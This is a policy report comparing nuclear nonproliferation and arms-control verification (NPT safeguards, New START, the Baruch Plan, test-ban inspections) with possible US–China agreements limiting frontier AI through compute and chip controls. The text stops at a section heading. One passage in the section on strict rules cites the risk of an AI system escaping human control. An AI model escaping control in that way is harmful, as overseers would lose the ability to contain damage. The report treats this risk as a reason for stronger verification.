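# Can a nonproliferation-style AI agreement bind the United States and China as well as third countries?

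## How the nuclear treaties divided states, and the question for AI

Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), most of the world's states promised never to build nuclear weapons and to let inspectors verify this, while five states that already had such weapons kept them. The treaty came into force in 1970 and has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The inspectors work for the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and their checks and accounts of nuclear material are called safeguards. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of the strains in current AI governance, reports that people who want international rules for advanced AI cite this system more often than any other model.

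In a second nuclear precedent, the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, limited their own arsenals through separate treaties, on terms that applied equally to both. An agreement on advanced AI would have to include the United States and China to achieve much, and it is not obvious which precedent fits them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on what such agreements should aim at and how they might end, assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. A gap that small hardly makes China a have-not, and neither government could force the other to comply without consequences it would find unacceptable. This report calls two states in that position peers, and every other state a third country.

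### The NPT's bargain

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs (UNODA), defines a nuclear-weapon state in Article IX as one that "manufactured and exploded" a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states qualified: the United States, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, France, and China, which carried out its first explosion in October 1964. A state that tested later remains a non-nuclear-weapon state under the treaty, however many warheads it builds. Changing the definition would take an amendment, which under Article VIII needs the votes of every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty.

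In a declassified paper held by the National Security Archive, US officials described Articles I and II as the core of the draft treaty. Article I bars the weapon states from transferring nuclear weapons, or control over them, to anyone, and from helping a non-weapon state make them. Article II bars the non-weapon states from receiving, making or acquiring such weapons, and from seeking help in making them. Neither article limits how many weapons the five weapon states may build for themselves.

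Article III requires only the non-weapon states to accept inspections. Each must accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, whether on its territory or under its control elsewhere. The five weapon states have no such duty, though they later voluntarily let inspectors into some of their civil plants. The article's second paragraph bars every party from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed for processing or producing it, to any non-weapon state for peaceful purposes unless safeguards cover the material. Because the treaty defines weapon states by the 1967 date, "any non-weapon state" includes countries that never signed. A non-weapon state that wants reactor fuel from a treaty member must therefore accept safeguards on that fuel, even if it hasn't joined.

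In return, the non-weapon states got Article IV, which affirms their right to peaceful nuclear energy and obliges members to facilitate the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge. They also got Article VI, in which "each of the Parties" undertakes to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. Summaries usually present this as the weapon states' promise to disarm, but it applies to every party and commits them only to pursue negotiations. It sets no deadline or numerical targets and provides for no inspections.

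When the United Nations voted on the text of the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968, four states voted against it (Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia) and 21 abstained, according to the IAEA's record. The abstainers included India, Argentina, Brazil and France, even though the treaty made France one of the five states allowed to keep nuclear weapons. Most of the states that opposed the text or abstained later joined. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, a review of how inspectors checked each kind of nuclear treaty, counts four states that built weapons after staying out or leaving. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea withdrew.

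The Non-Proliferation Treaty is formally easy to leave. Article X requires three months' notice and a statement of the "extraordinary events" that have put the country's supreme interests at risk. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, reports that the Paydari Front, a hardline Iranian party, called for withdrawal on 24 October 2026, objecting to the treaty's two tiers and arguing that recent wars had shown Iran's need for a deterrent. The foreign minister replied on 1 November that Iran remained a member. By 13 November, members of parliament were debating the issue, according to Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026).

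The treaty's five-yearly review conference ended in May without an agreed outcome, for the third time in a row. The last attempt at consensus broke down over language about Iran, so the failure is weak evidence that the treaty's unequal terms are collapsing. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, still told the nuclear-weapon states afterwards that they were wrong to expect others to keep their commitments while neglecting their own disarmament obligations under Article VI.

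### Ceilings for equals

The treaties between Washington and Moscow belong to arms control, which limits what states already have. The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* calls limits on existing arsenals "vertical" and limits on their spread "horizontal." New START, signed in 2010, was the last of the vertical treaties. Under Article II, as reproduced in the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *New START Treaty*, "Each Party shall reduce and limit" its forces to the same numbers: 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 launchers and bombers in all. Each side inspected the other directly, without the IAEA, up to 18 times a year and at short notice. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the limits excluded warheads in storage and counted a heavy bomber as one warhead, although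 it could carry 16 to 20. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

The two systems are linked, since the preamble of the 2002 US–Russian treaty, which Outlook India printed in full, cites the parties' obligations under Article VI of the NPT. China never joined the ceilings. Its government argued, in the Quincy Institute's account, that its smaller and less advanced forces exempted it. The United States and China have therefore both held privileged status under the NPT since China joined it, but they have never shared a numerical limit on nuclear arms. Neither system offers an example of the two governments inspecting each other's arsenals.

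### What an AI agreement would limit

An AI agreement needs to cover something that inspectors can find and measure, as the nuclear treaties did with warheads and uranium. A model's dangerous abilities would be the natural choice, but developers often learn what a model can do only after training it. Regulators have therefore used the amount of computing power (compute) that goes into training as a stand-in, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP as the threshold that had emerged for extra scrutiny. By its figures, OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP to train, some 10,000 times as much as GPT-2. An agreement could ban training runs above such a threshold, or allow them only after outside assessors had approved them.

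States could also agree to register chips and report where they are. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a ban on widely releasing a powerful model before testers have measured how much it would help someone build weapons of mass destruction. The most intrusive proposals would restrict research. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) gives an illustrative rule that would limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and require the finished model to score below a set mark on tests of AI research ability. There is little precedent for controlling ideas. The paper cites the American "born secret" doctrine of 1954, which classifies nuclear weapon designs from the moment someone conceives them, and a 2013 decision by the Wassenaar Arrangement, a multilateral export-control group, to add "intrusion software"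 to its list. The doctrine is a domestic secrecy law and the Arrangement coordinates export licences, so neither involves rival powers inspecting each other's laboratories.

Most verification proposals focus on chips, for reasons similar to those that led the IAEA to focus on uranium and plutonium. Baker explains that getting weapon-usable material is the hardest step in making a bomb, while design and assembly are relatively simple. The material is also rare and emits radiation. AI chips do not emit radiation, but the largest training runs need many thousands of them for months, and very few firms can make them. Belfield notes that the dual-use goods nuclear exporters control have between 6 and 59 manufacturers each, whereas many steps in making advanced chips depend on one to three companies.

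Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, give several reasons to track chips rather than the buildings that house them. Covert data centres may be hard to spot, and developers are learning to spread one training run over many sites, so a handful of modest buildings could do the work of one large one. The chips pass through a narrow supply chain before they reach any building. Inspectors could start with the existing methods of visiting declared sites, counting chips and installing cameras, if governments let them in.

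The nuclear parallel is weaker here because diverting uranium from a civil plant leaves a gap in the accounts, and enriching it too far changes the ratio of isotopes, whereas a forbidden training run can take place on declared chips that never leave their racks. Scher and Thiergart therefore treat finding the chips and checking what they compute as separate problems, and judge the second difficult. Baker and colleagues similarly separate confirming that declared computing is what its owner claims from confirming that no undeclared computing exists. A compute threshold also becomes less reliable as algorithms improve, because the same ability takes fewer operations, and a threshold that caught every dangerous model one year may miss some the next. Belfield acknowledges that his case for governing AI through compute would be much weaker without continued returns to scale, or with large algorithmic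 gains.

### What "nonproliferation-style" bundles together

The term "nonproliferation-style" covers unequal membership, strict detection and control of supply. The NPT combines all three, but an agreement could have some without the others. For example, two states could accept the same ceiling and very strict inspection, or a two-tier agreement could put stricter duties on some members but check compliance poorly.

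Unequal membership is the least promising of these between peers. The NPT is no precedent, since the United States and China both joined as weapon states. Its drafters could also divide states by the date of a nuclear explosion, a public event that either had or had not happened. AI has no such event, and any dividing line based on a seven-month gap would look like an attempt to freeze a temporary lead. Unequal membership is more workable for third countries, and it already has advocates. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, describes one such proposal, "NPT+", which would combine limits on the spread of advanced AI with norms of use and a share of the benefits. Such a two-tier treaty would face the same complaint that Iranian politicians now make about the NPT.

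Whether strict detection carries over to AI depends partly on why states accepted it for nuclear technology. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* presents safeguards as a condition of access to civil nuclear technology. On that reading, a peer with its own chips, models and engineers has less reason to accept them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* instead stresses a strong belief in the danger, and argues that governments willing to negotiate limits on AI at all would probably share such a belief. Baker's history supports this second explanation for the opening of the talks, which followed the 1962 Cuban missile crisis. Articles III and IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty read much more like a trade. Probably both motives were at work, and only fear could lead two peers to accept strict detection.

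Inspectors might also see sensitive work. Nuclear safeguards examine civil plants and leave weapon sites alone, but a large data centre may run a company's most valuable model one week and government work the next, on the same machines. Baker thought in 2023 that methods for checking chips without exposing the work on them could reduce this worry to a level that states had tolerated in the nuclear case. Two years later, Baker and colleagues still expected that a determined state could get around the hardware-based checks until much more research was done.

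Control of supply carries over best from the nuclear treaties to AI, but mainly against third countries. Under Belfield's "Secure Chips Agreement", a state could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its domestic regulation. This is Article III's supply condition applied to chips instead of uranium. Supply control is stronger for chips than for nuclear material because chip manufacturing is concentrated. It would also help with inspection, because export controls leave fewer governments holding large numbers of chips, as Scher and Thiergart point out. Against a peer, supply control works only until that peer can make enough good chips at home, and until then it is a form of pressure that needs no treaty. Scher and Thiergart allow that if export controls and tight security preserved the American lead, Washington might not need an international agreement at all,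 at least for a time. China would then be in the same position as other third countries, and Washington would not need to find terms that a peer would accept.

### Strict rules for peers, or the looser standard

One view is that the stakes of AI require the strict standard even between peers. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) treats the NPT and the chemical weapons treaty as the strongest precedents for AI rules with binding commitments and inspection. The better argument rests on the nature of the risk. Baker and colleagues reason that if a carelessly built system could escape human control and do damage everywhere, restraint by one side does little good while the other carries on. Weak inspection also makes cheating more likely, both by states seeking an advantage and by states that fear the other side may already be cheating. And where the leader is only seven months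 ahead, a secret project that gains half a year could nearly close the gap. The United States and China could accept the same ceiling and the same inspectors, so the strict standard would not require dividing states into haves and have-nots.

The rival answer is that peers will accept only what the superpowers accepted. Arms controllers call that standard "adequate verification". Inspectors must find militarily significant violations in time for the other side to respond, but may miss smaller ones. The record, as far as it goes, favours this view. The NPT exempted the five nuclear-weapon states from the duty to accept safeguards, and New START did not count stored warheads. Baker describes many pressures in past negotiations to protect secrets, hold down costs and respect sovereignty, and a state that nobody can coerce is free to give in to all of them.

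The record cannot settle whether the looser standard would be good enough for AI. Washington and Moscow could tolerate small violations because a few dozen hidden warheads matter little when each side has 1,550. A single hidden bomb matters far more in a country that had none, which is why the NPT's inspectors look for much smaller quantities. The disagreement over AI is largely about whether a hidden project would be more like a first bomb or a 1,551st warhead. If it is closer to a first bomb, the United States and China have a reason to want a stricter standard than either has accepted from the other before. They would still have to be willing to open their data centres, and inspectors would have to be able to find a project that small.

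## How strict each kind of treaty is about detecting violations

IAEA inspectors plan their work around the amount of material a state would need for a first bomb. The IAEA's current *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) calls this a significant quantity and defines it as the approximate amount from which inspectors cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive, after allowing for processing losses. For plutonium, it is 8 kg. For highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20% uranium-235, it is 25 kg of uranium-235.

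The agency also estimates how long a state would need to turn each material into finished metal parts for a bomb. These conversion times pessimistically assume that the state already has the necessary plants, has tested the processes, and has built and tested every non-nuclear part. The IAEA's 2001 edition set goals for how soon inspectors should notice a diversion, and the goals roughly follow the conversion times.

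| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Detection goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium or highly enriched uranium, as metal | 8 kg plutonium or 25 kg uranium-235 | 7–10 days | One month |
| The same materials as oxides or other unirradiated compounds | Same | 1–3 weeks | One month |
| The same materials inside irradiated reactor fuel | Same | 1–3 months | Three months |
| Low-enriched, natural or depleted uranium | 75 kg uranium-235 (or 10 tonnes natural, 20 tonnes depleted) | 3–12 months | One year |

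The 2022 edition keeps the same quantities and conversion times, and it still ties the frequency of inspections to the agency's timeliness goals. Even if inspectors meet the goals in the last column, others will not always have time to act. A state that held plutonium metal and had prepared everything else could finish the parts in 7 to 10 days, while inspectors aimed to notice within a month.

The system was strict partly because it treated states much alike. Between 1988 and 1995 the agency drew up its Safeguards Criteria, which list the checks for each type of plant. It assumed that any state might have the means to convert diverted material, whatever else it knew about that state. Two states with the same plant and the same material therefore got much the same checks, even if one was a close ally of the United States. The agency has since moved towards a plan for each state, based on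 such things as the state's nuclear industry and its record of cooperation. It can do less at some plants once it has concluded that all of a state's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It still does not judge whether a state intends to build a bomb when it does the analysis for these plans.

### How many items inspectors have to check

Inspectors rarely have time to measure every fuel rod or canister in a store, so they check a random sample. The IAEA calculates the size of the sample with this formula:

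n = N(1 − β<sup>1/d</sup>)

Here N is the number of items in the store, and d is the fewest items a state would have to empty to collect one significant quantity. β is the risk the agency accepts of missing the diversion, and n is the number of items to check, rounded up.

If inspectors pick n of N items at random, they miss a given emptied item with probability 1 − n/N, and they miss all d emptied items with a probability of about (1 − n/N)<sup>d</sup>. Setting that equal to β and solving for n gives the formula.

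Suppose a store has 1,000 canisters with 1.6 kg of plutonium in each. A state would have to empty five of them to get 8 kg. For a 90% chance of detection, β is 0.1 and its fifth root is about 0.631, so the formula gives 369.04 and inspectors check 370 canisters. For a 20% chance, β is 0.8 and they check only 44. The 2001 edition called these two levels "high" and "low". The 2022 edition adds a medium level of 50%, which would take 130 checks.

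The size of the loss that inspectors have to find matters just as much. If they only had to detect losses of 100 canisters or more, 23 checks would give the same 90% chance. If a single canister held a whole significant quantity, they would have to check 900 of the 1,000. A treaty that tolerates small violations is therefore far cheaper to verify and far less intrusive.

The 90% is a planning figure, and the real chance of detection can be lower. The formula assumes that inspectors will recognise any emptied canister they pick. A state could instead take a little from each of hundreds of canisters. Inspectors would then almost certainly pick some of them, but only precise instruments would detect the loss. The agency therefore divides each sample between quick, rough measurements and slower, more exact ones.

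Plants that handle plutonium or uranium as liquid or powder are harder to check because there are no separate items to count. Inspectors compare the amount that should be in the plant with the measured amount, and the agency calls the difference "material unaccounted for". Because of measurement errors, the difference is almost never exactly zero, so the agency sets a threshold for raising an alarm by fixing the chance of a false alarm in advance. The 2001 edition put that chance at 5% or less, and the 2022 edition gives 1% as an example.

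A low false-alarm rate makes real losses easier to miss. If a plant's measurement error has a standard deviation of 10 kg of plutonium, keeping false alarms at 1% means ignoring any shortfall below about 23 kg. A real loss of 8 kg would then raise the alarm only about 6% of the time. To catch that loss 90% of the time, inspectors would need to cut the standard deviation to about 2.2 kg. According to the glossary, the chance of detection is low when measurements are poor or when very large amounts pass through a plant. Cameras and seals help to cover the gap, but their contribution is harder to quantify than that of sampling, which has a formula.

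Inspections can take up a lot of a plant's time. Safeguards agreements cap routine inspections of a plutonium plant at a number of inspector-days a year equal to 30 times the square root of its inventory or yearly throughput in kilograms, whichever is larger. For a plant that handles a tonne, the cap is about 949 inspector-days. The agency normally gives such plants at least 24 hours' notice, but it may make some visits without notice.

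### The standard between Washington and Moscow

Arms control between the United States and the Soviet Union, later Russia, never had a counterpart to the significant quantity. The Congressional Research Service's *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control* (2011) reports that the United States has called a treaty "effectively verifiable" if it was confident of catching militarily significant violations in time to offset the threat. American arms controllers usually credit this definition to Paul Nitze, a negotiator with the Soviet Union and adviser to President Reagan. The definition contains no quantities, percentages or deadlines.

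In the 1970s, the usual word for the standard of verification was "adequate". A declassified paper from the NRO, the agency that runs American spy satellites, describes the verification measures of 1972 and 1974 as "deemed adequate" to confirm compliance, based largely on the experience of the late 1960s. *Negotiating Nuclear Verification* (Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026), a study that draws on the experience of former negotiators, reports that the United States and the Soviet Union verified both 1972 agreements entirely through satellites and other intelligence, without inspectors.

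The Reagan administration preferred "effective", and its allies meant the change as a rebuke. *The Verification Issue*, a Heritage Foundation advocacy paper from the 1980s, argues that American officials had wrongly dismissed Soviet violations as too small to matter. Its main example is the SS-25, a missile that it says broke the SALT II treaty and gave Moscow a real military advantage. The Heritage Foundation's case was partly about whether to sign such treaties at all, a larger disagreement that arguments about verification often conceal, according to the foreword to Allan Krass's 1985 book on verification. The change of word did bring more inspection, starting with the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. But the Nitze definition still let small violations go undetected, so the two terms set much the same standard.

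Arms control also differs from safeguards in who decides what counts as a serious violation. The IAEA sets its quantities and detection probabilities before inspectors arrive. In arms control, as Mayhew and colleagues explain, each government has its own view of what makes a violation "significant" and what chance of catching it is "acceptable", and the two sides agree on a workable standard as they negotiate. The Heritage Foundation's *Verification and the New START Treaty* lists factors a government should weigh in making this judgement, including the other side's record of compliance and the difficulty of responding if it cheats. A government that distrusts its rival can therefore hold the same treaty text to a stricter standard.

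The superpowers also tended to limit what they could already see. In the talks before the 1963 test ban, they could not agree on how many on-site inspections a complete ban would need. They banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in outer space, which each side could detect from afar, but did not ban underground tests. Later treaties limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large and hard to hide, and used counting rules for the warheads on them. The 2002 US–Russian treaty had no verification provisions of its own and relied on those of an older treaty.

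New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year across all of the other's strategic forces, a modest number compared with the IAEA's. In the treaty's first 11 months, the United States made 16 inspections and Russia made 17, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the two sides exchanged more than 1,700 notifications about their forces. Inspectors chose a declared base and checked whether the weapons there matched the data the host had supplied. Each inspection was a visit by a whole team, so it does not compare directly with an inspector-day, but the schedule still looks light when a single plutonium plant may have to accept hundreds of inspector-days.

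The rules for visits also restricted inspectors more tightly. Mayhew and colleagues describe the principle as "everything not explicitly allowed is banned". Any extra right that one government gained to inspect the other's bases also applied to its own. Detailed, current data on where missiles are would also help an enemy to target them.

New START had lighter inspections than the 1991 START treaty, although it set a much lower limit on warheads. START allowed each side 6,000 warheads and had a 74-page inspection protocol and permanent monitors outside missile factories. Mayhew and colleagues say the two governments let START lapse in 2009 and negotiated something simpler mainly because of cost. If the risk from cheating had been the only consideration, the cut from 6,000 warheads to 1,550 should have led to stricter inspections.

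### Why a few dozen extra warheads were tolerable

The superpower treaties were meant to keep either side from becoming able to destroy the other's forces in a surprise attack. Thirty hidden warheads would have added about 2% to a force of 1,550 and left the other side well able to retaliate. New START's own rule for counting bombers left out more than that, since 20 bombers with 16 weapons each would have added 300 warheads that the treaty did not count.

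Each side could also respond to cheating in kind. If Washington had found a few dozen extra Russian warheads on missiles, it could have loaded some of its own from storage. It would have had time to do so, because the extra warheads would not have changed the outcome of a war in the meantime.

Most neighbours of a new nuclear state cannot respond by building their own nuclear weapons without leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty themselves. The useful response is to stop the bomb from being built, so inspectors must report a violation while the material is still being made into a weapon. This is why the International Atomic Energy Agency sets short deadlines for detection.

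Small violations become less tolerable as arsenals shrink, even between the same two rivals. Mayhew and colleagues point out that a hidden 10% matters much less when the total is 4,000 warheads than when it is 100. If all states had given up nuclear weapons, one or two hidden warheads could have strategic consequences. The looser standard was safe for Washington and Moscow because they were near-equals and each had thousands of weapons. Two near-equals that agreed to a total ban on something dangerous would face a detection problem much closer to the IAEA's.

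### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

The strict standard had a serious gap because its significant quantities, deadlines and sampling formula all concern material that a state has declared. A 90% chance of noticing five empty canisters does not help inspectors find a secret plant elsewhere. Iraq's clandestine programme, discovered in 1991 after the Gulf War, was one of those that exposed this gap. Iraq belonged to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections, yet in Baker's account it nearly developed nuclear weapons.

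Under the standard safeguards agreement, the agency could ask for a "special inspection" at places beyond its routine access, but it first had to consult the state concerned. Demanding such an inspection came close to accusing the government of cheating. Baker notes that, because of this higher political bar, inspectors investigated suspect sites much less often than they later could.

In 1993 the IAEA began Programme 93+2 to check that a state's declaration was complete as well as correct. Some of the new measures needed no new legal powers. For example, inspectors could wipe surfaces at places they already visited and look for tiny particles of uranium or plutonium, which can reveal past nuclear work. Other measures required states to accept new duties, and in 1997 the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol as a template agreement for these.

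A state with an Additional Protocol must report on a much wider range of nuclear activities, including some places that hold no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit such places on 24 hours' notice, or two hours for another building on a site where they are already working. They are not allowed to "mechanistically or systematically" check everything a state reports, and a state can ask for "managed access" to protect commercial secrets or information that would help others build weapons. These duties bind only states that have brought a protocol into force.

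The protocol made it easier to visit a suspect place, but someone must first have a reason to suspect it. According to Baker, the IAEA relies on its own limited information and on tips that national intelligence services volunteer. When the agency concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear activity, it means that it reviewed all the evidence and found no indication of any. It attaches no figure, such as 90%, to that judgement. It first reached such a conclusion for a state in 1999. The strict standard is therefore numerical for declared material but relies on informed judgement for hidden plants.

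South Africa shows how much access inspectors may need to be confident that a declaration is complete. After dismantling its nuclear weapons, it let them go "any time, anywhere" to reconstruct the history of the programme, as Mayhew and colleagues recount. But South Africa wanted others to believe it had disarmed, so its case is a poor guide to what a state with an active programme would allow.

### What the record can show

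Baker reviewed how well inspectors had detected violations under three kinds of treaty and found no known major failure in the strongest system of each kind. Those systems are safeguards with an Additional Protocol for treaties against the spread of nuclear weapons, the 1987 missile treaty, START and New START for limits on American and Russian arsenals, and a worldwide network of about 300 sensor stations for nuclear test bans. Inspectors or sensors caught every known attempt at a serious violation under these systems, but Baker counts at most a few.

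Earlier safeguards without the protocol did worse, repeatedly failing to find undeclared facilities, especially before the 1990s. Baker adds that in every such case the weapons programme was discovered or abandoned before it produced a bomb. This is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't show that inspections worked, since Iraq's programme was discovered after a war.

The perfect record of the strongest systems is weaker evidence than it sounds, mainly because nobody can count undetected cheating. An attempt usually becomes known because someone detected it, so a list of known attempts will tend to show a high detection rate however good the inspectors are. Secrets sometimes come out later, when a government falls or an official defects, so the record of a treaty that ended decades ago is more informative. The Additional Protocol is younger, and any failures have had less time to surface.

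There are also too few cases to draw strong conclusions. If there were three attempts, for example, a system that catches only half of all attempts would still catch all three one time in eight. Few attempts might mean that inspections deterred cheating or that governments had little interest in cheating. A government planning a secret programme also has a reason to avoid an Additional Protocol, so the states that have one are probably less likely to cheat than the rest.

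The threshold for a "major failure" is also much lower under safeguards than under New START. The two systems may have equally clean records, but New START's inspectors had a much easier standard to meet. Test bans were easier still to verify, because sensors can detect an explosion's shock waves from far away, and Baker finds no clear case of a violation.

A treaty can fail even when detection works. The United States concluded that Russia had developed a missile banned by the 1987 treaty, and Russia made accusations of its own. Mayhew and colleagues largely blame the treaty's collapse in 2019 on the two governments' failure to make full use of the commission they had set up to settle such disputes. Baker's review measures whether inspectors noticed violations, while the Nitze definition also requires a response that takes away the violator's gain.

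## What the recognised nuclear powers accepted for themselves

In June 1946, the United States proposed that an international body run all dangerous nuclear work in every country, including its own. This was much stricter than the standard it later settled for with Moscow.

### The Baruch Plan

The proposal grew out of a report that a board of consultants wrote for the State Department in March 1946, usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. The physicist Robert Oppenheimer did most to shape the report, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. The consultants did not think inspection could work by itself, and warned against inspection "superimposed on an otherwise uncontrolled exploitation of atomic energy by national governments" (quoted in Mayhew and colleagues). An inspector in a national uranium plant has to work out whether the owner is using a legal plant for something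 forbidden. The consultants wanted to take such plants away from governments.

Bernard Baruch presented the American version to the UN Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June. His speech, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), called for an International Atomic Development Authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity that could threaten world security, and license and inspect the rest. It would also control the world's uranium and thorium and hold the sole right to do research on atomic explosives. Baruch argued that giving the Authority the sole legal right to run dangerous plants would make inspection easier, because any such plant in other hands would be an "unambiguous danger signal", and nobody would need to measure whether a few kilograms of material had gone missing.

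But the Authority's own plants would stand in many countries, and a government could seize one. Baruch estimated that a country would need several years to make a bomb from nothing, but might need only 12 months if it seized a plant, or less if it had prepared in secret. He therefore wanted punishment to be quick and certain. Under the UN Charter, each of the five permanent members of the Security Council could veto sanctions, so he wanted to remove the veto in this field. Los Alamos National Laboratory describes the consultants' earlier scheme as relying on transparency and cooperation, and the Carnegie Endowment (2005) credits Baruch with adding automatic punishment. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only when the whole system was working.

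Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, replied five days later with a draft treaty that reversed the order. States would promise never to use, make or store atomic weapons, and would destroy all their stocks within three months. Inspection could come later, as a supplement. In the UN Security Council's *Hundred and Sixth Meeting* (1947), he called the American plan one-sided and said it aimed at a monopoly for one country. In the UN Security Council's *Three Hundred and Twenty-First Meeting* (1948), he described it as a kind of international trust under American control. He answered the objection that a government could break a simple ban by saying that the same objection applied to any treaty.

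Each government wanted the other to take the risk first. Under the American sequence, the Soviet Union would have given up control of its uranium while the United States still had bombs. Under the Soviet sequence, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before the two sides had agreed how inspections would work, so a secret Soviet programme could have continued. According to OSTI, the US Energy Department's technical information office, Washington was demobilising its army, feared the Soviet troops in Europe, and would not give up its atomic deterrent without adequate controls.

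Soviet records make it doubtful that better terms would have won Stalin over. In the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the historian David Holloway describes cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. On 7 November 1946, Molotov reported that the Americans were attacking the Soviet position for leaving out international control. He proposed adding special inspection bodies, and Stalin agreed two days later. This conceded little, because the inspectors would have worked within the Security Council system, where Moscow had a veto. In August 1945, Stalin had also started a crash programme to build a bomb. Gromyko concluded forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up, and that he understood President Truman would not give up atomic weapons either. This is one participant's recollection, but it fits what both governments did.

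The commission adopted the plan at the end of December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Kihss (1946) reported in the newspaper article *U.N. Commission Adopts Baruch Atom Plan, 10-0* that Gromyko repeated his objection to losing the veto and that observers expected him to oppose the plan in the Security Council. States could therefore vote yes with little risk of having to accept the plan's controls. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, found that radical schemes for control could attract broad support in these years, but that the support could be "tenuous and cynical". The commission continued to debate where inspectors could go until 1949, when the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power.

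The Soviet Union had no bomb when it turned the plan down, but it expected to catch up, and nobody could compel it to accept. Two of the American government's science advisers, Vannevar Bush and James Conant, had estimated that the American and British lead would last three or four years at most. China's position in AI resembles the Soviet one in 1946, except that the gap is a matter of months. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* cites a warning from Boudreaux and colleagues that rivals will not see a plan as fair if it locks in one country's technological advantage. An AI agreement that let the United States keep its best models until controls had been shown to work would have that defect.

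### Three inspections or seven

By early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union had large arsenals and were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. They agreed that some foreign inspectors would have to visit, because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, offered three inspections a year, and the United States wanted seven. They also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, according to *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on what arms control can teach the designers of AI agreements.

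A made-up example shows how much the difference between three and seven inspections mattered. Suppose that in one year 50 tremors on Soviet territory could have been tests, that one of them was, and that inspectors picked tremors at random. Three inspections would have had a 6% chance of finding the test, and seven a 14% chance. If five of the 50 had been tests, the chances of finding at least one would have been about 28% and 55%. Real inspectors would have done better, because they would have gone to the most suspicious tremors first. Even so, seven inspections would not have made Washington confident of catching a single test, though three would have made a long series of tests risky.

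Daley reads each number as a government's judgement of how much uncertainty it could live with, rather than as a seismologist's finding. Each visit that reduced the uncertainty was also a chance to spy. The two governments settled that year for a treaty that left out underground tests.

Technical arguments made it harder, as well as easier, to agree on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Drawing on Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, Daley describes the dispute over "cavity decoupling", which means muffling a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground hole. The method could work, but how well depended on the rock, the digging and the other traces a test leaves. Opponents of a complete ban assumed the conditions most favourable to cheating, while supporters stressed how hard the method would be to use and what would happen to a government that got caught. Daley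 expects the same dispute over any limit on the computing power used to train AI models, because politicians who oppose an agreement can present every conceivable way of cheating as proof that it can't be verified.

An international Group of Scientific Experts later spent two decades developing and testing methods that went into the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996. The treaty provides for on-site inspections when a monitoring network detects a suspicious event, but no such inspection has taken place because the treaty has not come into force.

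The 1963 talks are evidence that a great power might admit a rival's inspectors, because Moscow had accepted the principle and was negotiating how much inspection to allow. But Khrushchev never had to honour his offer, and the 1946 cables show that a Soviet leader could approve inspection on paper for tactical reasons.

### Voluntary inspections

The NPT required inspections of civil nuclear plants in West Germany and Japan but not in the United States. Industrial countries without nuclear weapons complained that inspectors would burden their firms and might expose commercial secrets, while American competitors were exempt. President Johnson responded in December 1967 by offering to open American civil plants to the IAEA as well. All five recognised weapon states eventually signed such agreements, called voluntary offers. China's, the last, came into force in 1989.

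Much of the text in these agreements resembles that of ordinary safeguards agreements, but each government decides what its own agreement covers. It gives the agency a list of civil plants, and the agency chooses a few to inspect. China's agreement applies to nuclear material in peaceful facilities that China designates. All five agreements exclude weapon sites, and a government can remove items from its list.

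The IAEA inspects only a handful of the plants that the nuclear powers have offered for inspection. It would gain little from inspecting more, and its inspectors are more useful elsewhere. In Japan, 8 kg of missing plutonium could mean a secret bomb programme. But China and the United States can lawfully make bombs from other material, so a full set of accounts at one civil plant reveals almost nothing about their arsenals.

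Voluntary offers partly answered the complaint about commercial fairness. As a precedent for AI, they show only that great powers will tolerate inspectors who cannot limit anything. Washington or Beijing would readily open some commercial data centres to inspection if it could choose the sites and exclude its military computing, but the other side would be as worried as before.

### Checking weapon material without learning its secrets

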